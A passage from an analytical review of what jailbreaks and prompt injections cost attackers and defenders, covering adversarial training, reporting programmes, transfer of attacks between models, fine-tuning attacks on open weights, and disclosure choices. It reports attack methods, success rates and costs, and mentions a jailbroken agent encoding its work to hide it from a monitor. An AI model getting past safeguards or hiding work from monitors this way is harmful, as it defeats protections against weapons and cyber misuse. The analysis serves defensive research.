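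### Training attacker and defender together

Meta has tried to keep the attacker up to date by training it alongside the defender, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvGame, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The attacker model rewrites a request, the defender answers, and a judge model compares pairs of answers. The attacker and defender both update after every batch.

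AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request, or an evasive answer to a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to rewrite each kind of request to look like the other, and the defender has to learn to tell them apart. If any bad answer earned a reward, the attacker could succeed by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. A separate check makes sure that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

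These are the attack success rates before and after training, for the team's main version:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% → 10% | 49% → 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |

AdvGame protects strongly against PAIR and TAP, which reword requests much as its own attacker does. It is weaker against GCG's unreadable strings, which the team would leave to a separate filter. CAT, which trains on embedding attacks, did better against GCG than against PAIR and TAP. In both cases, the model became most robust to attacks like those it was trained on.

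Paulus and colleagues also tested an attacker trained to format its requests correctly but not to get better at jailbreaking. The defender trained against it was just as useful but less safe. A developer who wants the full safety benefit therefore has to keep paying for the search for attacks throughout training. Each AdvGame run used 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours. At $5 per processor-hour, a 48-hour run would cost about $3,800.

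The trained Llama model answered 70% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, some of which are written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 99% for the original model. On XSTest, which also tests for needless refusals, the trained model did slightly better than the original. A version of AdvGame that used GRPO made Llama even harder to break, with GCG succeeding only 9.4% of the time, but that model answered only 46% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests.

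### Blocking a jailbreak from a few examples

A developer can also wait until a new jailbreak appears and then train a filter to block it. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that this works with only a few observed examples. A language model writes many variations on them, and the developer trains the filter on the enlarged set. The filter greatly reduced the success of the observed jailbreaks and some it was not trained on, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

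When a developer needs to block a known attack quickly after a model's release, thousands of reworded copies are useful for training a filter to recognise the attack in other forms. The copies are much less useful for discovering what else might work, so before release the developer needs varied attacks to find as many weaknesses as possible.

Rapid response also reduces how much searching the developer has to do, because attackers and outside researchers do some of it. But somebody has to notice or report the jailbreak, and the first users of a new attack may cause harm before the filter is ready.

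### Jailbreaks that never reach the developer

As jailbreaks become easier to find, more well-meaning outsiders will find them, and many have no good way to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

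In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. In the model with a hundred holes, a jailbreak like this is a hole the developer never gets the chance to repair.

The non-disclosure agreements also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other companies, even though a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Developers grade the severity of reports themselves, mostly by unpublished rules, and they have an incentive to play down a serious finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer later, which gives the developer a reason to leave a report unanswered.

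Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the channel after a reported cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

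Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, though it will help only if the models' developers respond to the reports.

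People would still have to check the reports a clearinghouse received. Automated search can produce findings faster than people can review them, which is how Project Glasswing ended up with a backlog of unrepaired software flaws.

### Automating the fix

AI agents can take over some of the work of devising defences, just as they invented new attacks in the *Claudini* experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injections, to train out of small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the score. They produced 1,601 methods in total.

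The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of the results, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The jailbreak benchmarks included an optimised suffix, a role-play persona and a reworded request, so a method had to work against all three. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests. PISmith's collection had a similar problem, because success against a narrow target gave little protection elsewhere.

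With several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on larger models. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems where people had submitted any. The comparison favours the agents, which tried about 150 methods per problem, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But each agent cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, plus processor time, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

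The fixes still made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. Scores on IFEval, which tests this, fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. These fixes passed the team's check for lost abilities because the test samples were so small that the check could reliably catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The team also ran MMLU without the chat template, the setting that had hidden the R2D2 model's refusals in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. For the ten main runs, the check didn't cover refusals of harmless requests.

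The agents also scored their defences mostly on fixed sets of attacks. In a further test, an auditor model invented new jailbreaks in conversations of up to five turns, and the trained models usually did better than the originals. Nasr and colleagues used a much harder test, with hundreds of attempts per case, and broke defences that had looked nearly perfect. The team could run a similar search against each new method to find out whether it would hold up, and a search that took less compute would make this practical for far more of the 1,601.

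## What attackers pay besides the search

The argument that defenders gain more relied on a guess that attackers spend a fifth of their budget on search. Several teams have since published what it takes to break particular models, in computing time, money or hours of expert work. The computing often costs a few cents, while the expert work can cost thousands of dollars, and much of that work also goes into finding the attack.

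### A few cents of computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ arithmetic operations to process $L$ tokens. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GCG's gradient search took an average of 521 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench. PAIR took 80 trillion, and ready-made templates took 41 trillion.

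The attacks' running times allow a rough estimate of their cost. One GCG run covered 200 requests with up to ten rounds each and took 3 to 10 hours on a single L40S graphics processor, depending on the size of the model. Assuming the processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs 1.5 to 5 cents, and each success costs 3 to 10 cents if half of the requests succeed. PAIR and the templates took at most an hour per run, or at most half a cent per request. Even at five times the rental price, a successful GCG attack would cost no more than 50 cents.

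The developer's training changes how much compute an attack needs. The next table shows how many trillions of operations per request each attack needed to reach a 50% success rate after each stage of Tulu 3's training.

| Stage of training | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After imitating example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| After learning from preferred answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
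| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The model was hardest to break after the first stage of fine-tuning, when neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% success within ten rounds. The later stages, which developers use to make a model more capable, halved the compute needed for the template attack. On a small Qwen model with extra safety training, the compute needed for that attack also varied about fivefold by category of harm, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end.

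These differences in robustness are large, but the sums of money involved are small. For example, a defence that makes a one-cent attack ten times more expensive raises its cost to only ten cents.

A success in these tests is a single harmful reply from a small open model with no filters around it. An attacker who wants a closed model's help with a whole project needs a jailbreak that keeps working from one request to the next.

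### Pricing a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it costs to find such a jailbreak for four closed models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that could be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

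The team tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Three automatic graders checked whether each reply complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information. Checked against human labels on 600 replies, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the results probably understate how many attacks worked.

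A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to a second test with 24 requests, and those that passed were tested on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
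|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the team's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. An attacker needs only one but has to make sure it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also made a stricter estimate. It assumes that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising combinations on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. It also counts near-copies of the same trick as less than a full find. Under this estimate, finding one universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The team found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model.

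The two methods can give different results for which domain is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, the lowest figure for that model. The stricter estimate is $206, the highest of the four domains where the team found a universal jailbreak for Grok. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed the size of the first test, the threshold for passing it and the definition of universal.

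The random search cost FAR.AI an estimated $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, based on the average cost per find and the number of finds. Either developer could easily have paid for the same search, so its cost doesn't explain why these weaknesses remained. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Grok 4.5 had none for biology, but at least as many as before in the other domains. Grok's developer seems able to fix this kind of weakness when it tries.

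### Where the $14,200 comes from

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. They use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a share $q$ of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that $n$ random picks miss every one of them is about $e^{-qn}$, and this falls to 5% when

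$$q=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 picks without a find, we can be 95% confident that $q$ is below 0.3%, so someone picking at random would need more than 333 picks on average. Timm and colleagues get the $14,200 by applying this limit to the cost of testing combinations.

The estimated floor depends on how much testing the team did. If 2,000 combinations had failed, it would have doubled, even with the same models. The floor is also identical for both models in all five domains, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of them is safest.

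The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. With $q$ at 0.3%, an attacker who gave up after 33 picks would spend about a tenth of that amount and have a 9% chance of success.

The estimate also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which would have been too expensive to run on so many requests. Timm and colleagues expect such attacks to do particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An adaptive search might therefore find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200, but it might also cost far more.

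Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for some of the models released since July on a private set of jailbreak tests. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons worked 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These gaps look much smaller than the hundredfold difference in FAR.AI's results, but Gray Swan counts individual successes, which are easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

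### Hours of expert work

Of the combinations FAR.AI's expert chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% were for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations. At those rates, the expert would need an average of 1.3 tries to find one for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, while random search would need 16 and 56. Skill therefore reduces the amount of search needed, and an attacker without the expert's experience can partly make up for it with more attempts, which is more practical when each attempt takes fewer resources.

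The toolkit also took skill to build, and Timm and colleagues point out that their prices apply to an attacker who already has it. A simple web search would turn up some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes, according to an estimate in the leaderboard's announcement. Combining them into thousands of working tests takes longer.

In public competitions, a minority of participants account for all the successes. Gray Swan lists 4,508 red teamers who made 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 of them (26%) ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The others may have been less skilled or may have given up sooner.

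The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how long its experts take to do it. Davies compared two models released six months apart. Davies's team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar change as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The time also depends on the request. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, it needed between 30 minutes and five hours, and it had broken every model it tested.

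Those figures are from 2025. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now takes a determined expert weeks.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a rate of $150 an hour for a researcher. At that rate, ten minutes costs $25, seven hours cost $1,050, and three 40-hour weeks would cost $18,000. For the best-defended models, the search is expensive because of the labor, so cheaper processors would barely lower the cost. Software that could do the expert's work would lower it a great deal, and the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran was already nearly as successful as the best individual in their competition.

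Davies expects attacks to become more complex, at least in areas with dedicated attackers. He attributes most of the improvement in safeguards so far to companies' investment in defence, including separate filters and extra training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Breaking a model without such investment may not require an expert. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

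### Bans and detection

A company that notices someone sending hundreds of harmful requests can close the account. How much this costs the attacker depends on the price of a new account. Gleave considers bans a weak defence at present. Anthropic doesn't allow customers in China to open accounts, but he says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make it cheap to get around the ban. This is anecdotal, but it suggests a determined attacker can replace a lost account.

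His suggested fix is a minimum deposit for new accounts, which would make each replacement cost real money without requiring customers to prove who they are. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, a 24-attempt search has a 79% chance of finishing before the first ban. PAIR needed about that many attempts when it succeeded against GPT-4. A search with 800 attempts, the limit in Nasr and colleagues' tests, would use up about eight accounts, which would cost $40 at $5 each or $800 with a $100 deposit on each.

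The cost of bans depends on the number of attempts, so a method that needs a tenth as many attempts also cuts what attackers spend on accounts to a tenth. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce this cost. Developers don't pay it, because they can attack their own models as often as they like. A deposit therefore makes search more expensive only for attackers, provided they search on the company's own service. They may be able to avoid most of the cost by preparing the attack on a substitute model.

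A 1% risk per attempt is an assumption, and the true risk could rise if the company connects the new accounts to the old ones. The risk also continues after the search. An attacker caught using a jailbreak may lose the jailbreak as well as the account.

### Worse answers

A jailbroken model may comply but still give a bad answer. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope, and their ease of use.

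Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse the answers get. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so the team trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse ordinary questions about maths and biology. They then used jailbreaks to get answers and compared those answers with the known solutions. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

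$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy without safeguards}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without safeguards}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't raise the tax.

PAIR reduced accuracy on maths by as much as 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it by almost nothing. An attack's success rate didn't clearly indicate how much accuracy would be lost. Larger models didn't do better than smaller ones, across a range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The team also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its own safeguards by rewording maths problems to sound dangerous, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

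A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much smaller tax on stronger models. The team, at Anthropic, tested Claude models on biology questions using 28 jailbreaks. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the results of the best, as a careful attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning at the maximum setting, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 answered more questions correctly on all five tests than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker gained more from the better model than they lost to the tax.

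The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is an automated search developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack, and between 92% and 100% of the attack's test requests got past Anthropic's filters, depending on the model. Attacks that hid the request in a complicated code sometimes got past the filters too, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. Versions of the automated search that were better at getting past the filter didn't make the answers any worse.

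Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. But their results don't show that it has disappeared for every attack. Their 28 jailbreaks don't include PAIR or TAP, two rewording attacks that had some of the largest losses in the earlier study. They also tested only Claude models, and most of the jailbreaks couldn't get past current filters.

Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on long tasks. In a preliminary test, an agent based on Opus 4.6 did biology research with nine of the jailbreaks, and its average score fell by 40%. On single questions, the same model's score fell by only 8% to 15%. The agent had to keep its work encoded to hide it from a monitor, but it often slipped back into plain text, so a real monitor might have stopped it. Zhu and colleagues hadn't fully adapted the attacks to agents, however, and a more careful attacker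 might lose less performance.

Small losses can also add up over a project. Suppose a project has ten steps, the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. Without a jailbreak, the project succeeds 35% of the time. A 2% tax on each step lowers this to 28%, a 7.7% tax to 16%, and a 33.1% tax to 0.6%. An attacker who can recognise a wrong answer can ask again, so the tax is highest for people who know little about the subject, and cheaper search doesn't give them that knowledge.

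### Which attackers does search hold back?

How much of an attacker's budget goes to search depends on which model they want to jailbreak and what the rest of the project costs. The examples below use search costs of $278 for a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro and $18,000 for three weeks of expert work on a better-defended model, and they assume values for the other costs.

| Search cost | Other costs | Share spent on search | What a tenfold cut in search costs buys |
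|---|---|---|---|
| $278 | $5,000 | 5% | 1.05 times as many attacks |
| $18,000 | $5,000 | 78% | 3.4 times as many |
| $18,000 | $500,000 | 3% | 1.03 times as many |

The assumed share of 20% is therefore too high for some attackers and far too low for others. A group that needs a laboratory, materials and trained staff will spend little of its budget on the jailbreak, even for the best-defended model. An experienced criminal hacker who wants programming help may already have everything else, so cheaper search would help them a lot.

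Prompt injection also has few costs after the search. With Chen and colleagues' program, the search costs less than $2.50 per test case. A further price cut would save an attacker hardly any money, but the attacker could afford many more attempts against agents that usually resist.

These shares describe people who can already afford an attack. Someone with $3,000 can't pay for three weeks of expert work, but could pay $1,800 if the price fell tenfold. Cheaper search could therefore bring in new attackers even if it saved existing ones very little. Whether they could do serious harm would depend on their skills and equipment.

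Most attackers can also choose which model to attack. According to the leaderboard's announcement, someone refused by one model will probably try others until they succeed, give up or get caught. If a model that costs a few hundred dollars to break is good enough for their purpose, they have no reason to spend $18,000 breaking a better-defended one. Cheaper search against the best-defended models therefore matters mainly to attackers who need what only those models can do. It will matter to more attackers if the developers of less secure models catch up on security.

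## Who can use a cheaper attack

A more efficient attack method saves money only for people who can run it. In the scaling calculation, attacks became cheaper when both sides shared the saving and more expensive when the developer kept it private. Who gets the saving depends on who has access to the model's weights and whether the inventor publishes the method.

### Models behind an interface

Customers of a closed model can't run embedding attacks on it. An embedding attack found on another model doesn't help them, because each model has its own embedding space and, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, the attack can't transfer directly. So when a developer trains a closed model with CAT or a similar method, only the developer benefits from the reduced compute of embedding attacks.

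Attack text sometimes carries over from one model to another. In 2023, the GCG strings that Zou and colleagues made on open models often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but rarely on Claude 2. The researchers suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models used to find the strings, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Later tests mostly found less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tried GCG strings on 13 open models. The strings worked on several models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, but almost never on the six whose safety training used preferences between answers. Strings made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 even failed on the 13-billion-parameter version. Meade and colleagues got results similar to the 2023 ones on most of the models they retested,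 so they attribute their different conclusion to studying a wider range of models.

Prompt injections show a similar pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. Some of the injections had been optimised for a single task and others for many at once.

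| Target model | Single-task injections | Many-task injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search ran) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues made jailbreak strings on a tiny Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. They measured a 15% success rate. Both models come from the Qwen family, so the rate against an unrelated product could well be lower.

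More search didn't raise that 15% much. The success rate climbed over the first few rounds and then levelled off well below 50%. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to closed models improved during the first half of a 500-step search and then declined, apparently because the strings had become too specialised. If attacks become cheaper, an attacker therefore gains little by searching longer on the substitute.

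They could make more strings instead. If each string had an independent 2% chance of transferring, 50 strings would give a 64% chance that at least one works. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 processor-hours per single-task GCG injection, so 50 would cost $375 at $5 an hour, or $37.50 after a tenfold price cut. But the attacker would still have to try up to 50 strings on the real target, where somebody may notice. Strings from the same search method also probably tend to fail together.

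### Why transfer has weakened

One explanation is that companies train their models in increasingly different ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide some support for this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested them on 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close neighbours in both models' internal activations. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

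Patches may also have lowered transfer rates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the 2023 rates on GPT-4 and gives fixes by OpenAI as the most plausible reason. But not every later test has found rates near zero. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG strings transferred 17% of the time to GPT-4 and 15.5% of the time to GPT-3.5, though both were old models by then.

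If jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, attackers can try to make their substitute more like the target. Angell and colleagues trained open models to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, adding some refusals so that the imitation kept its safety behaviour. Jailbreaks made on the imitation worked better against the target than jailbreaks made on the same model before this training. All the targets in these experiments were open models, but the method needs only the target's replies. A company that bans people for harmful requests wouldn't catch an attacker sending harmless ones, although it might notice how many were sent.

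Images may offer another route, since many closed models accept them and an attacker can adjust pixels by small amounts, as with embeddings. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that such attacks transferred only between very similar models. Attacking eight near-copies of a target at once produced an image that worked on the target almost every time, but outsiders rarely have near-copies of a closed model.

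Attackers often do better by searching on the target model itself than on a substitute. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that open substitutes are a serious danger because no black-box method could produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models. FAR.AI's random search has since found such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Hofer and colleagues tested injections against GPT-5, those transferred from GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time, while those from TAP, which needs only the target's replies, succeeded 4.7% of the time. Across four separate searches, TAP's many-task injections hijacked GPT-5 at least once in 30% of test cases.

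Gradients weren't much help even where they were available. On Qwen3-4B, GCG did at least as well when its gradient-guided shortlist was replaced with random token swaps. So a closed model's developer can keep the efficiency gains from embedding attacks to itself, but anyone can use better black-box search.

### When anyone can download the weights

A person who runs an open-weight model has every kind of access the developer has, and no company monitors the conversation. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack got Llama 2 to start complying with every harmful request in their test, although some answers then got stuck repeating a phrase. CAT limits how far its training attacks can move each embedding vector, but a real attacker can ignore that limit, as Schwinn and colleagues did.

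With 100 tokens of text, the whole attack takes about 37 trillion operations on average, which a modern graphics processor can finish in under a second. Making the attack ten times cheaper would save this attacker a fraction of a cent.

Fine-tuning is even more convenient, because the attacker does it once and never has to search again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, which gives outsiders part of the same power. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro were vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks of this kind.

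AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks much faster for open-weight models than for well-defended closed models, but poorly defended closed models took them about as long as open-weight ones. According to the summary of Davies's talk, the gap between open and closed models is a factor of 15.

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why the comparison with weak closed models matters. The model refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, according to *Security Stress Test*. Each jailbreak took the testers between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, or $38 to $375 at $150 an hour. They used only DeepSeek's own interface, not the weights, so a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have failed too. Unlike the developer of a closed model, however, DeepSeek can repair only its own service, not the copies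 people have downloaded.

Cheaper adversarial training therefore does little to stop jailbreaks of open-weight models, because the attacker can remove the protection. It does help against prompt injection, because someone who runs an email agent on an open model is the potential victim and has good reason to keep the protection.

The attacker can still study the same weights, which is how the methods from the *Claudini* experiments beat MetaSecAlign in every test case. Users may be able to make such attacks harder by fine-tuning their own copy of the model. *Snare* (2026) reports that attack strings transfer much less between a base model and a version adapted with LoRA, which trains a small add-on without changing the original weights.

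### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extend adversarial training to attacks on the weights themselves. In simplified form, their method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

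where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it. The first term is small if the model stays safe after the attack, and the second is small if the original model is still useful. The inner loop is now a whole fine-tuning run, so a cheaper simulated attack would help the developer directly.

It isn't clear how much protection this gives. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. The original tests had covered too few attacks, as had the tests of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

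Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

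For an attacker here, finding 300 million tokens of relevant text would be much harder than getting the computing power to train on it, and cheaper attack search doesn't help with finding text. Training a model of that size on that much text takes about $1.2\times10^{19}$ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H200 processor running at 40% of its peak speed, which costs about $45 at $5 an hour. AISI considers the early evidence on filtering promising but says it is still unclear how precise and effective the technique can be.

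The weakness of open models also limits how long closed models' defences matter. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker may only need to wait until an open model can do the same work. AISI argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives others time to prepare.

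### Publishing an attack method

A developer or researcher who invents a better attack has to decide who else may use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors to consider in that choice. Publishing helps attackers more if they wouldn't have found the method themselves and have the skill and resources to apply it. It helps defenders more if the same is true of them, and also if publication brings more people to work on a fix, if a good fix exists, and if that fix can easily reach everyone who needs it.

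Publishing a software flaw is often the better choice, since the vendor can usually write and distribute a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the same is true in their field.

OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal. The company says this keeps the model's malicious abilities out of attackers' hands while its public models still benefit from training against it. The decision looks sound on Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. Few attackers could afford the computing power to train an equivalent, but almost anyone could use the finished model, since it writes the attacks itself. It could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, so a release would have exposed many products whose developers had no fix ready.

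Withholding GPT-Red also has drawbacks, because other companies can't train their models against it and outside researchers can't use it to check how robust OpenAI's models are. OpenAI could address this without releasing the weights by running GPT-Red against other developers' models on request, or by giving them its attacks some months before anyone else. It has already published a technical paper on the system, but that mainly helps organisations with enough computing power to repeat the training.

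The case for publishing GCG was stronger. It was a small change to AutoPrompt, which was already public, so a capable attacker might have found it anyway. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they released the paper and code. Defenders got a standard test and an attack to train on, and some companies seem to have blocked the published strings. Publication changed little for jailbreaks of open-weight models, because users could already fine-tune the refusals away. It matters more for prompt injection against open-weight agents, since no company can push a fix to everyone who runs one.

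FAR.AI tells developers about the weaknesses they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Sharing a weakness that has no patch can still pass Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because a business that learns of it can add its own filters or choose another model. One of the three DeepSeek jailbreaks had also been on social media since the previous version, so attackers learned little from hearing that it still worked.

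AI agents may weaken the case for keeping attack methods secret. If an agent on a $20 subscription can invent a comparable attack, withholding a paper delays attackers less. But the *Claudini* agents did much worse without a library of published methods, so secrecy could still slow attackers down.

### Developers without a GPT-Red

Most companies that build AI agents can't train an attacker on OpenAI's scale, but they can afford a basic automated search. Hofer and colleagues' TAP runs took an average of 0.6 hours on one H200. Their full single-task test had 80 cases with four runs each, which comes to 192 processor-hours, or $960 at $5 an hour, plus fees for the models that wrote and scored the attacks. A TAP search for one injection that works on many tasks took 2.4 hours, or $12, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG.

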